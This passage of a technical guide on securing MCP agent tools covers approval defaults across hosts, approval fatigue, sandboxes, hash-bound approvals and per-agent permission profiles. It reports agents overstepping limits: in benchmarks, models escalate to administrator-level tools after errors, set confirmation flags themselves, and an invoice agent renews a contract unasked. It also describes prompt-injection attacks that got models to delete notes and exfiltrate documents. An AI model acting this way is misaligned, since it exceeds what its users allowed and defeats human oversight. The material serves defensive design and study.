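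Elicitation is the only way within MCP for a server to reach a person, and very few servers use it. A review of all 36 repositories that mention it found 168 tools, in 19 of the repositories, that by default ask the user before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question, 130 of these tools can still run without the user's answer. Of those, 100 fall back to a flag that the model can set, and 30 go ahead without any check. The other 38 refuse.

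### What hosts do by default

If servers rarely request human approval, only the host can still catch a destructive call. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source hosts, favouring the most popular of each type. Of these, 25 were applications and 16 were SDKs, the code libraries developers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced an ordinary tool call through each host's code, assuming a fresh installation or the simplest documented use of an SDK. A second agent from another company independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each.

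Of the 41 hosts, 32 have no approval step by default. These are all 16 SDKs, including the OpenAI Agents SDK and Google's Agent Development Kit, and 16 of the 25 applications, including Cline, Goose, LibreChat and n8n. Seven applications, including VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed, prompt before ordinary calls. OpenAI's Codex CLI uses the tool's annotations to decide whether to prompt. Qwen Code began as a copy of Gemini CLI, but its developers replaced the prompt with a classifier.

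On 39 of the hosts, a destructive label made no difference to an ordinary call, because the host either prompts regardless or ignores the label. Only six of the 32 hosts without an approval step show elicitation requests to the user by default. On the other 26, a T3 tool runs as if it had no confirmation. One database server in the registry requests confirmation before deleting a whole database, but deletes it anyway if the host can't relay the request to the user, as happens with Cline and LibreChat in their default setups.

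### The live runs

The researchers checked some of these results by running seven hosts against a harmless test server that could list and delete notes. When the deletion tool had only a destructive label, the coding assistant opencode and four SDKs deleted a note on request without asking anyone for approval. When the tool required a confirmation flag, the model supplied it. Codex CLI and another coding assistant, Crush, showed a dialog, and cancelling it stopped the call. All the outcomes matched the reading of the code except one in opencode, whose released version did not yet support elicitation.

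They then added a prompt injection. The user asked an agent to list the notes and delete one, but the list contained planted text telling the model to delete another note too. Five low-cost models each attempted the task 240 times, spread across the four SDKs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never tried to delete the second note. The other four models deleted it in 479 of their 960 runs, from 10 of 240 for Gemma 4 to 215 of 240 for GPT-4o-mini. Across those four models, each SDK had between 105 and 126 deletions in 240 runs, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of SDK.

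With only a label on the tool, all 180 attempts at the planted deletion succeeded. A confirmation flag did little to stop them. Even when the planted text didn't mention the flag, models found it in the tool's schema or refusal message, and 127 of 169 attempts succeeded. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted every injection, but when the user requested the deletion, it set the flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs instead of checking with the user first.

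The researchers didn't test stronger models, so these rates don't predict how those models would behave. The runs do show that these four SDKs had nothing to stop a bad call once a model issued it.

### Combining the two sides

Either the host or the server can ask a person to approve a destructive call, so measuring how often approval is missing requires checking both sets of defaults. Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host. For the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced approval by default. The host asked for approval in 31.9% of pairs and the server in 2.9%. In the rest, the server refused the call or a classifier decided. Including the SDKs raises the share without enforced approval to 74.9%.

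The 60.7% is close to the 64% of applications with no approval step, because the servers contribute so little. The result therefore depends on which applications are in the list. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, lowers the figure to 47.5%, almost exactly what it would be if those seven added no unapproved pairs. The researchers judged these seven from documentation because they couldn't read the code.

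The study also counts pairs of tools and hosts, and apart from corrections for how it sampled the tools, it gives an obscure tool on a rarely used host the same weight as a popular combination. It describes default settings, but some operators turn approval on and some users click "always allow", so the share of real calls that run without approval could be higher or lower. It does not measure whether people read the prompts they receive.

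Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, looked at far more hosts in less detail. They collected 1,723 MCP applications from GitHub and had a language model classify each one's code, using categories they had developed by reading 50 applications. Only 37.2% had a step that blocks a tool call until the user responds. Many more, 77.2%, let users enable or disable servers or tools in advance, and one in five had neither control.

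The two studies measured different things, so the 37.2% isn't directly comparable with the eight of 25 applications that Yao and colleagues found asking for approval by default, although the proportions look similar. Majeed and colleagues recorded whether an application has an approval step, which may be switched off. They cite the desktop assistant 5ire as an application that asks before each call, whereas Yao and colleagues found no approval in its default setup. The two teams may have examined different versions, or the option may be off in a fresh installation. In addition, nearly a third of the applications in the larger collection are developer tools or infrastructure, such as proxies that pass calls along, and some of those may have no user to ask.

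### Why neither side asks

Many MCP servers leave approval to the host. The developers of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, wrote that it skips its own confirmation by default because MCP clients already control destructive calls. That is true of VS Code but not of Cline, and a server can't detect whether the host has asked anyone for approval.

SDK developers leave approval to the application developer. This is reasonable up to a point, because an SDK has no screen of its own and its developers can't know whether an application should ask through a dialog, a chat message or an email. Seven of the 16 SDKs have a dedicated approval option, and five more let the application developer run code before each call. But an application developer who follows the simplest documented example gets neither, and may not realise there was a decision to make, since the agent works fine without an approval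 step.

Approval prompts also hurt demonstrations, where an agent that stops to ask before each step looks slow and timid. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a similar problem with Claude Code's cautious defaults, which kept users from starting a large task and walking away. The reason to leave `require_approval` off is even stronger for the shop's nightly job, because no employee is awake to answer.

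The shop's developers could make `require_approval` harder to forget by giving it no default, as with `allowed_actions`. Whoever wrote the nightly job would then have to decide what it may do without approval. The same change in an SDK would break every existing program that relies on the default, which is probably one reason SDK maintainers haven't made it.

### What asking by default would cost

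Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen to the 25 applications under three different changes:

| Change | Destructive pairs without approval | Destructive pairs that the server refuses | Harmless flagged pairs where the user must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
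| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Better support for elicitation would barely help, because so few tools use it. Making every tool fail closed would eliminate unapproved calls but also make most combinations unusable. In some of them, the server would refuse a call even after the user approved it in the host's own dialog, because the server cannot learn of that approval. The researchers suggest changing the protocol so that hosts could declare that they obtain human approval, and servers would refuse only when nobody was asked.

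Changing the host's default to require approval fixes most cases, and it requires action from a few dozen host developers instead of thousands of server authors. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools mislabeled as safe. Including the tools that the search program missed would raise that to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. A host could catch some of these by exempting only tools marked read-only, but it would then also prompt for harmless changes.

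The drawback is that unnecessary prompts rise from 32.5% to 82.6% of the pairs in which a flagged tool turned out to be harmless. These figures leave out most tools, because the search program didn't flag 14,716 of the 16,711 it found. Many of those are probably lookups, which would also produce unnecessary prompts wherever the read-only label is missing.

### Approval fatigue

More prompts can make each one less effective because people stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company saw this within weeks of releasing Claude Code, and that users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

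A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were presumably fine. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour was under study. At some point in each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

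The testers worked in an artificial environment and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own code might do better. Anthropic also published the results in an announcement promoting its alternative to prompts. But low stakes don't easily explain why the rate fell as prompts accumulated. Testers who got through 50 prompts may, however, have clicked quickly from the start.

Users who tire of approval prompts also switch them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. A host that prompts too often can therefore end up with as little oversight as one that never prompts.

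Anthropic promotes a classifier, called auto mode, as the alternative. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers caught only six that it missed. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Where users keep that default, a second model now checks commands that Claude Code, a leading host, used to ask a person to approve.

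An earlier evaluation, in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was less favourable. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, asking an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) also cites an independent stress test that found substantial miss rates, especially when the scope of the user's request was unclear.

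This evidence counts against asking about every call, but it doesn't support having no check, which is the default on 32 of the 41 hosts. It also comes entirely from coding, where a developer may see dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. The shop's staff might see eight, each showing an order and an amount. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than safety, but they show that people engage with a question when it is infrequent and clearly matters.

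### When nobody is there to answer

An unattended agent can't wait for approval, but it can refuse actions that need it. In the live runs, Codex CLI refused every variant of the deletion when it had no interactive user. Docker's *Permissions* describes a "restricted" mode for this situation in Docker's agent software. Calls that Docker classifies as safe run silently, and the software denies all others without asking, unless the owner has written a rule that allows them. By default, read-only tools run and everything else needs a person's approval.

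Under a rule like this, the shop's nightly job could still find stale orders and list the proposed deletions for an employee to approve in the morning. The job would take a few hours longer, but the employee would answer one approval request instead of a hundred.

Docker lets an agent's author declare a default mode, including one that runs everything without asking, so an agent downloaded from someone else may skip approval by default. Any settings the user has made take precedence. Docker also warns that these permissions aren't a security boundary and recommends a sandbox for stronger isolation.

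### Sandboxes and undo

A sandbox reduces permission prompts by making more calls safe to run without approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code in which shell commands can change files only in the current project folder and can connect only to approved internet addresses. A person has to decide only when a command tries to go beyond those limits. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. The company stresses that both limits are necessary because without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out private keys, and without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

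Data can also leak through approved addresses. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the traffic because Cowork needs to reach Anthropic's servers. Anthropic now treats approving an address as granting access to everything available there, and a proxy rejects requests that carry somebody else's credentials.

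A sandbox also can't replace approval for a tool whose purpose is to affect the outside world. The shop's `refund` has to reach the payment provider, so a sandbox that blocked it would break the tool. For such tools, the developers can make mistakes reversible instead. Railway did this after the PocketOS incident by keeping deleted volumes for 48 hours. The shop could hold each refund for an hour before sending the money, so that an employee could cancel it. But the delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and one wrong refund among fifty may take longer to notice than a deleted database, which is obvious within minutes.

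*Shall We Approve?* (2026) combines the two approaches for coding agents. Its software saves a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the proposed command there with networking disabled, and records what the command does. An approver then keeps the result or restores the snapshot based on what the command did, which is often hard to predict from its text. This works only for effects that stay inside the container, so it would suit a file deletion but not a refund or an email.

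### Approving one exact call

A person's approval offers little protection if the call that runs differs from the one they approved. Weng points out that the approval dialog in coding agents often contains a summary the agent wrote. An attacker who has hijacked the agent can make it describe a harmless change while a different command runs, or push the dangerous part of a long command out of view.

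His remedy is a mediator, a separate program that shows the person the actual command and ties the approval to a hash of it. If the agent then submits anything else, the hash doesn't match and the mediator refuses. For the shop's refunds, the same idea might look like this:

```python
def refund_order(order_id, amount):
    call = ("refund_order", order_id, amount)
    if not approvals.use_once(digest(call)):
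        approvals.request(call)   # appears on a staff-only page
        return "Waiting for an employee's approval"
    pay_refund(order_id, amount)
```

An employee sees the order number and amount on a page the agent can't reach. Approving the call stores the digest and lets the agent repeat the call once. If the model changes the amount from 240 to 2,400, the digest changes and the function requires approval again. The model can't supply this approval itself, as it could with a confirmation flag.

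The method is much harder to apply to a shell. Weng tested a prototype on 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary programs, for example to read protected files. It let 10.0% through without a warning, all of which used programs on its trusted list. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 commands from normal use as impossible to inspect, and each of those would require a prompt. A longer list of trusted programs would mean fewer prompts but more missed attacks. The prototype also assumes that the agent can't bypass the mediator or draw over its dialog, and Weng did not build those protections. This kind of approval is far more practical for narrow tools such as a refund, which has only two arguments, both of which an employee can read.

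Matching arguments still don't guarantee the same effect. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* describes "stale consent", in which circumstances change between the approval and the call. Suppose an employee approves the refund for order 1187, and a colleague pays it by hand before the agent repeats the call. The arguments are unchanged, so the digest matches and the customer receives the money twice. Course slides from UT Austin recommend including preconditions in what the person approves. Here, one precondition could be that nobody has refunded the order yet. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties each approval to the state of the records involved. If somebody approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer works.

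*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that a series of individually reasonable approvals can also produce a result the user had ruled out. An employee might let the staff assistant export a list of customers for a report, and later let it send "the report" to an outside printing company. Each request looks ordinary, but together they disclose the customer list. The paper proposes a ledger that shows the approver what the pending action would complete when combined with earlier ones. Far fewer unsafe effects went through when the paper's monitor could block actions. The ledger needs trustworthy records of where each piece of data came from, and a host can keep those records only for calls that pass through it.

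## One tool definition shared by agents with different risks

Approval settings and credentials have to suit the agent that uses them, but the public chat agent, the staff assistant and the nightly job all share the `orders` tool's settings and database account. Splitting `orders` into four well-designed tools would not fix this if every agent got all four on the same terms, because a stranger could still get the public chat agent to call `refund_order`.

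### Four questions about an agent

An agent's risk profile describes how it could go wrong and how bad the result would be. It depends mostly on whose text the agent reads, what it can reach, who watches it, and what its worst tool call is. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, includes similar questions. For the last one, it uses the term "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make a decision. By this definition, a refund could be the agent's worst call only if it goes through without waiting for an employee.

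| | Public chat agent | Staff assistant | Nightly job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose text does it read? | Anyone who opens the website | Employees, and customers through their orders | Customers, through their orders |
| What can it reach? | Every order, and refunds | Every order, and refunds | Every order, and refunds |
| Who watches it? | Only the customer | The employee who gave it the task | Nobody until morning |
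| What is its worst call? | A refund to a fraudster | A refund that a delivery note asked for | Deleting every open order |

The three agents have the same reach only because they share a definition. Their jobs don't require it.

Suppose the developers improve the definition with the staff assistant in mind. The tool can search all orders, because employees who handle complaints need to, and `require_approval=True` makes each refund wait until the person in the conversation approves it. This is reasonably safe for the staff assistant, but the same definition doesn't properly protect the other two agents. In the public chat, the person in the conversation is the customer, who will approve a refund to himself, and the search returns other customers' names and addresses to anyone who asks. In the nightly job, there is no person in the conversation, so the refund either never happens or, if the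 tool fails open, happens without approval.

### Sharing code without sharing authority

Sharing the code is still a good idea. If each agent had its own copy of the order lookup, a developer who fixed a bug in one copy could easily forget the other two. The agents should share the query, the input validation and the error handling, but each needs its own permissions, credential and approval rule. The shop could write the lookup once and have each program supply the rest:

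```python
def make_find_order(db, may_see):
    def find_order(order_id):
        order = db.get_order(order_id)
        if order is None or not may_see(order):
            raise LookupError("No such order")
        return order
    return find_order

# public chat agent, once per conversation
chat_lookup = make_find_order(
    chat_db, lambda order: order.customer_id == login.customer_id)

# staff assistant
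staff_lookup = make_find_order(staff_db, lambda order: True)
```

The model in the public chat can supply any order number, but it can't change `login`, which the website sets when the customer signs in. Like `allowed_actions`, `may_see` has no default, so nobody can forget to set it.

### The confused deputy

Programmers knew the danger of a shared credential decades before MCP. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

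The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted partly on the user's authority and partly on its own, and could not specify which it was using when it opened a file. He adds that the code for the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong later when Tymshare let the compiler write in the directory where the compiler was stored.

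The original `orders` tool has the same fault. A customer in the public chat asks about order 1188, which belongs to a neighbour, and the model calls `get` with that number. The handler uses the shop's database account, which can read every order, and nothing checks that the order belongs to the customer, so the database returns the neighbour's address. The handler is correct for the staff assistant, because employees are allowed to see every order, but it became wrong when the developers connected the public chat to it.

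Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to choose which authority to use for each file, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy prefers capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies a resource and permits the reference's holder to use it. A user would then pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and nobody could pass on access they didn't have. The chat agent's lookup uses part of this idea, since the developers build it for one customer and it gives access only to that customer's orders.

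Shen and colleagues list the confused deputy among MCP threats and warn that attackers can exploit a proxy between clients and servers to bypass the consent each client should obtain. OpenAI recommends giving agents short-lived credentials for a particular task and resource rather than long-lived or shared ones. Separate accounts also make an incident easier to investigate. If all three of the shop's agents use one account, investigators can't tell from the database's log which of them deleted an order.

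But checking the caller's authority has the same limit as an allowlist. It can't stop a malicious delivery note from triggering a refund the employee is entitled to make.

### Tools that are harmless apart

Two tools that are each safe for an agent can be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that an attacker can steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The attacker plants an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent follows it, collecting the private data and sending it out.

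The staff assistant already has the first two properties, because it reads customers' records and their delivery notes. If the developers add a tool that fetches web pages so that the assistant can check a courier's tracking site, it will have all three. A reviewer who looked at the lookup tool and the fetch tool separately would find no fault in either. Willison blames MCP for encouraging users to combine tools from different sources. He considers the possible ways to send data out almost limitless, since even loading an image or offering a link to click can transmit it. In the GitHub attack described earlier, a single server supplied all three properties.

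One tool is enough to complete the trifecta in the public chat agent. The agent already reads untrusted messages from strangers, and its replies to them count as external communication. If it can also look up any order, an attacker can ask for other people's orders. The same lookup is much safer in the staff assistant, whose replies go to an employee.

The trifecta covers only data theft. A malicious note that triggers a refund harms the shop even if no information leaves it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to such cases. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

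- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously. It needs human approval for its actions or another reliable check. Meta adapted the format from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which tells browser developers to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

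The rule leads to a different design for each of the shop's agents. The staff assistant needs all three properties to do its job, so an employee should approve its refunds. The nightly job runs with nobody available to approve its actions, and it needs B and C to clean up orders, so the developers should remove A by giving it a lookup that returns dates and statuses but no delivery notes or other text that customers wrote. Because the public chat agent can't avoid A, its developers should leave out the tools that change orders and limit its lookup to the customer's own records, so that it has nobody else's data to disclose.

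An agent can also switch between pairs during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems.

Willison (2025) likes the rule, but in *Prompt injection*, a collection of his posts, he objects that Meta's original diagram marked every pair as "safe". He points out that untrusted input combined with the power to change things can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as files in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend heavily on what a developer counts as sensitive. A developer who reads B as "private data" could give the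 public chat agent a tool that cancels orders by number, count only A and C, and conclude that it needs no approval.

The rule also covers only prompt injection. A nightly job with B and C satisfies it, but the model could still misread "stale" and delete every open order. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege. Meta also acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly, which weakens the fallback for agents with all three properties.

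OWASP's advice to limit what an agent can do matters because attempts to filter out malicious instructions can fail. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Willison summarises, 14 researchers attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training). They bypassed most of the defences in more than 90% of attempts, even though most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers could adjust their approach after each failure, as a determined criminal would.

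### Do agents use privilege they don't need?

Surplus permissions would matter less if agents did not use them in ordinary work. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do, using ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege tools, any one of which can complete the task. In one task, the user wants to change an employee's manager in the company's records. The lower-privilege tools make the change through the normal personnel process, with its checks and notifications. The higher-privilege tools include one that writes directly to the employee database and one that makes the update with master credentials.

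Two language models checked that every tool was sufficient for its task, and human reviewers then discarded unclear cases. The lower-privilege tools returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent had up to five turns and could retry, try another tool or stop. Yang and colleagues measured the share of tasks in which the agent used a higher-privilege tool before it had tried every lower-privilege one.

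Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for the similarly small Llama-3.1-8B, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since the much larger Qwen3.5-397B had a rate of about 33%. Most models were more likely to choose administrator access or skip a safety check than to choose a tool that affected more people or records than necessary.

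GPT-5.2 mostly chose tools with excess privilege after an error. It chose a higher-privilege tool first in 5 tasks, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Yang and colleagues conclude that failures make an agent less confident in the lower-privilege tools. The counts alone can't establish this, because the study had no comparison in which those tools worked.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested three small models with and without tool failures. When every tool worked the first time, Qwen3-8B used a higher-privilege tool in 8.1% of tasks. When the first call to each lower-privilege tool failed, the model used a higher-privilege tool prematurely in 56.6% of tasks. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rate rose from 6.1% to 63.4%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 12.9% because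 it rarely switched to a higher-privilege tool after an error and often called tools that didn't exist.

The benchmark's main measure misses much of the unnecessary use of higher-privilege tools. It doesn't count a switch to one of these tools after an agent has tried all three lower-privilege tools, even though a second call to any of those three would have succeeded in this version of the test. By this measure, Kimi K2.5 escalated prematurely in 18.0% of tasks, but it used a higher-privilege tool at some point in 87.3%.

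The results undermine the assumption that an agent will ignore a powerful tool because its job doesn't require it. If the shop's nightly job has both a tool that archives one order and a tool that rewrites the orders table, a brief outage of the first could lead the agent to use the second. However, the tasks are simulated, and few real agents have six interchangeable tools. The models also had no instruction to prefer weaker tools and no information showing that a retry would work. Trying another route after an error is understandable, since a person whose usual form is down might also ask an administrator to make the change.

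Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably reduce its use of excess privilege. Yang and colleagues applied AgentAlign, a safety training method for agents, to two small models. Qwen2.5-7B's harm score on a separate benchmark of harmful tasks fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of excess privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's use of excess privilege fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Training aimed directly at privilege worked much better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%, but developers who rent a model from a large provider usually can't retrain it.

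### Labels and instructions

Those developers can still tell the model which tools are powerful. Parkinson and colleagues ran eight models on all 544 tasks under five conditions. The first changed nothing in the setup. The second added an instruction to use the minimum necessary permissions, avoid elevated privileges, and retry at the same level after a failure. In the third, each tool's description ended with a label such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10". The fourth combined the instruction with the labels. In the fifth, a control, each description ended with a typical response time instead of a privilege label.

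The middle columns of the table show the share of tasks with premature escalation, as ToolPrivBench defines it. The last two columns show the share of tasks the agent completed without any higher-privilege tool.

| Model | Nothing added | Labels | Instruction | Both | Safe completion, nothing added | Safe completion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
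| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

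Labels reduced premature escalation on every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had almost none to begin with. The response times did not reduce it on any model, so the content of the labels mattered. The plain instruction worked clearly better than the labels on the three Qwen models and about as well on DeepSeek, Kimi and GPT-5.2.

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of higher-privilege tools. In one task, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels or the instruction, it tried one ordinary tool, received an error and switched to a higher-privilege one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once each before making the same switch, which no longer counted as premature. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked. With DeepSeek, labels even raised the share of tasks in which the agent ever used a higher-privilege tool, from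 62.9% to 71.3%.

The instruction had an advantage because it told the model to retry, and the benchmark's tools always worked on the second call. Real outages can last longer. The labels also had an advantage because their costs perfectly separated the stronger tools from the weaker ones in every task. In a smaller test on two models, randomising 30% of the costs removed little of the labels' benefit. This suggests that honest labelling errors would do little harm, but also that a model may follow a false label from a malicious server.

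Some differences between models need careful interpretation. Llama-3.1-8B's rate with nothing added was 12.9% here and 55.9% in the original benchmark, and it appeared to improve with labels partly because it failed to finish tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed few tasks safely because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which would be a good outcome for a public chat agent. For both Claude and GPT-5.2, the instruction alone produced more safe completions than the combination.

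For the shop, the instruction takes a few lines of prompt and the labels a few words per tool, so both are worth adding where an agent needs tools of different strengths. The shop still has to decide which tools each agent gets. Even with the best of the four approaches, five of the eight models completed fewer than a third of the tasks without using a higher-privilege tool. When Uppala removed tools according to the agent's role, the models could no longer choose them.

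### How one definition spreads

A company with several agents often keeps its tools in a shared registry so that teams don't write the same tool twice. The tool's author knows what the code can do but not which agents will import it, while the team building an agent knows who will talk to the agent but may have read only the tool's description. Each can reasonably assume the other has thought about permissions. OpenAI recommends that a registry record a tool's owner, its expected effect, and the deployments that may use it. A team with a new agent then has to request access, and somebody has to compare the tool with the agent's risk profile.

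A sub-agent, which is a second agent that the first one starts to handle part of a task, can receive tool definitions without anyone importing them. Claude Code lets users write a separate tool list for each sub-agent, but a framework that makes this list optional needs a default. Copying the parent's tools is convenient because the sub-agent then never lacks a tool that its parent has, but the two agents may carry very different risks. For example, the staff assistant might start a sub-agent to read customers' reviews on outside websites. The sub-agent reads far more text from strangers than its parent does, and the employee probably sees only its summary. If it inherits `refund_order`, an agent that should only read websites can pay out money. The sub-agent needs only a page reader. Its summary can still carry an injected instruction back to the parent, so the parent's refunds need approval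 as well.

Permissions also accumulate. Someone adds one to finish a task, and it stays afterward because it causes no visible trouble and few developers want to risk breaking something by removing it. Tymshare's compiler shows how an added permission can make old code unsafe without anyone editing that code. A read-only tool can also gain write access in an update, so OpenAI advises companies to block new actions until the tool's owner has reviewed them. It also prefers permissions that expire. Teams then have to request the ones they still need again, and the rest lapse without anyone having to remove them.

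### Per-agent rules in Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for keeping cloud systems running, has rules at three levels. Customers can create several custom agents within it, and Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes who may set rules for them:

| Level | Who sets the rules | Possible rules | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Administrators | Allow, ask, deny | All custom agents and conversations |
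| Custom agent | Administrators or the agent's author | Allow | One custom agent |
| Conversation | Any user | Allow | One conversation |

When an agent calls a tool, the software first looks for a rule that denies the call, then for one that allows it, then for one that requires approval. An agent's author can therefore write a rule that exempts the agent from an approval prompt but, sensibly, can't override a denial that an administrator set for all agents.

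Giving one agent fewer powers than the others is much harder. A company might have one custom agent that diagnoses faults and another that removes old servers, and only the second should be able to delete anything. A global rule denying deletion would block both. The administrator could instead set a global "ask" rule, which requires approval for deletions, and add an allow rule for the second agent. In Review mode, the diagnostic agent would then have to wait for a person's approval before deleting anything. In Autonomous mode, the software approves "ask" requests automatically, so the diagnostic agent could delete servers too.

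The difficulty is that a call runs by default if no rule matches and the tool has no approval requirement of its own. Rules that can only add permissions would work well for individual agents if every agent started with none, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults requires. Here, they add permissions to an agent that may already have many.

Administrators can fill the gap with hooks, which run before the rules apply. A hook can deny a call that the rules would allow, or allow one that a global rule denies, so a global denial holds only if no hook overrides it. Only administrators can create hooks, and the software logs each override. Rules can also match the text of a command. For instance, `bash(az * delete *)` covers Azure deletion commands, but it doesn't apply to the tool that runs Python scripts. To prevent deletions, an administrator also has to restrict that tool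 and the agent's permissions in Azure.

### What many grants cost

A single definition shared by every agent is easy to maintain. Granting tools individually requires a decision for each pair of agent and tool. The shop's three agents and four tools require 12 decisions, which a developer can review in a few minutes, but 20 agents and 50 tools require 1,000. Microsoft's limit of 1,000 patterns at each level suggests that it expects some customers to write many rules.

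A long list of exceptions can itself become a security problem. Hardy recalls that Tymshare's rule for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each new permission made some previously secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke a legitimate program. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult may also push users toward less governed alternatives, such as an employee's personal agent with a copied password.

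Grouping agents by risk profile avoids most of this work. The shop could define one set of grants for agents that talk to the public, one for agents that work with an employee, and one for agents that run unattended. With 20 agents and 50 tools, three profiles reduce 1,000 decisions to 150, plus one decision per agent about which profile fits. Most of the 150 would be easy, since no public agent should have tools for refunds or deletions. A new agent could start in the narrowest profile that lets it do its job. If it needs one extra tool, its developers can add a grant with a named owner and an expiry date instead of widening the profile for every agent in it.

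Agents with the same answers to the four questions can safely share a whole definition. If the shop opened a second office, the staff assistant there could use the same tools as the first office's assistant, except for the credentials, as long as employees in both offices had the same duties and could see the same customers. Every agent could have a tool that returns the shop's opening hours, because no caller could do significant harm with it.

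Even a good profile only sets an upper limit on what an agent may do. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a lapsing subscription to document-signing software and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The company using the agent permits payments to that vendor, and the amount is within the agent's limit, but nobody asked the agent to sign a new contract. Preventing this through permissions would require granting them separately for each task, which makes sense for signing contracts but is excessive for looking up a parcel.

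## Reviewing and repairing a tool set: a worked example

The shop's `orders` tool has all five faults. The order of the repairs matters because the developers have to know what each action does before they can split the tool sensibly, and they need separate tools before they can give each agent a different set.

### The inventory

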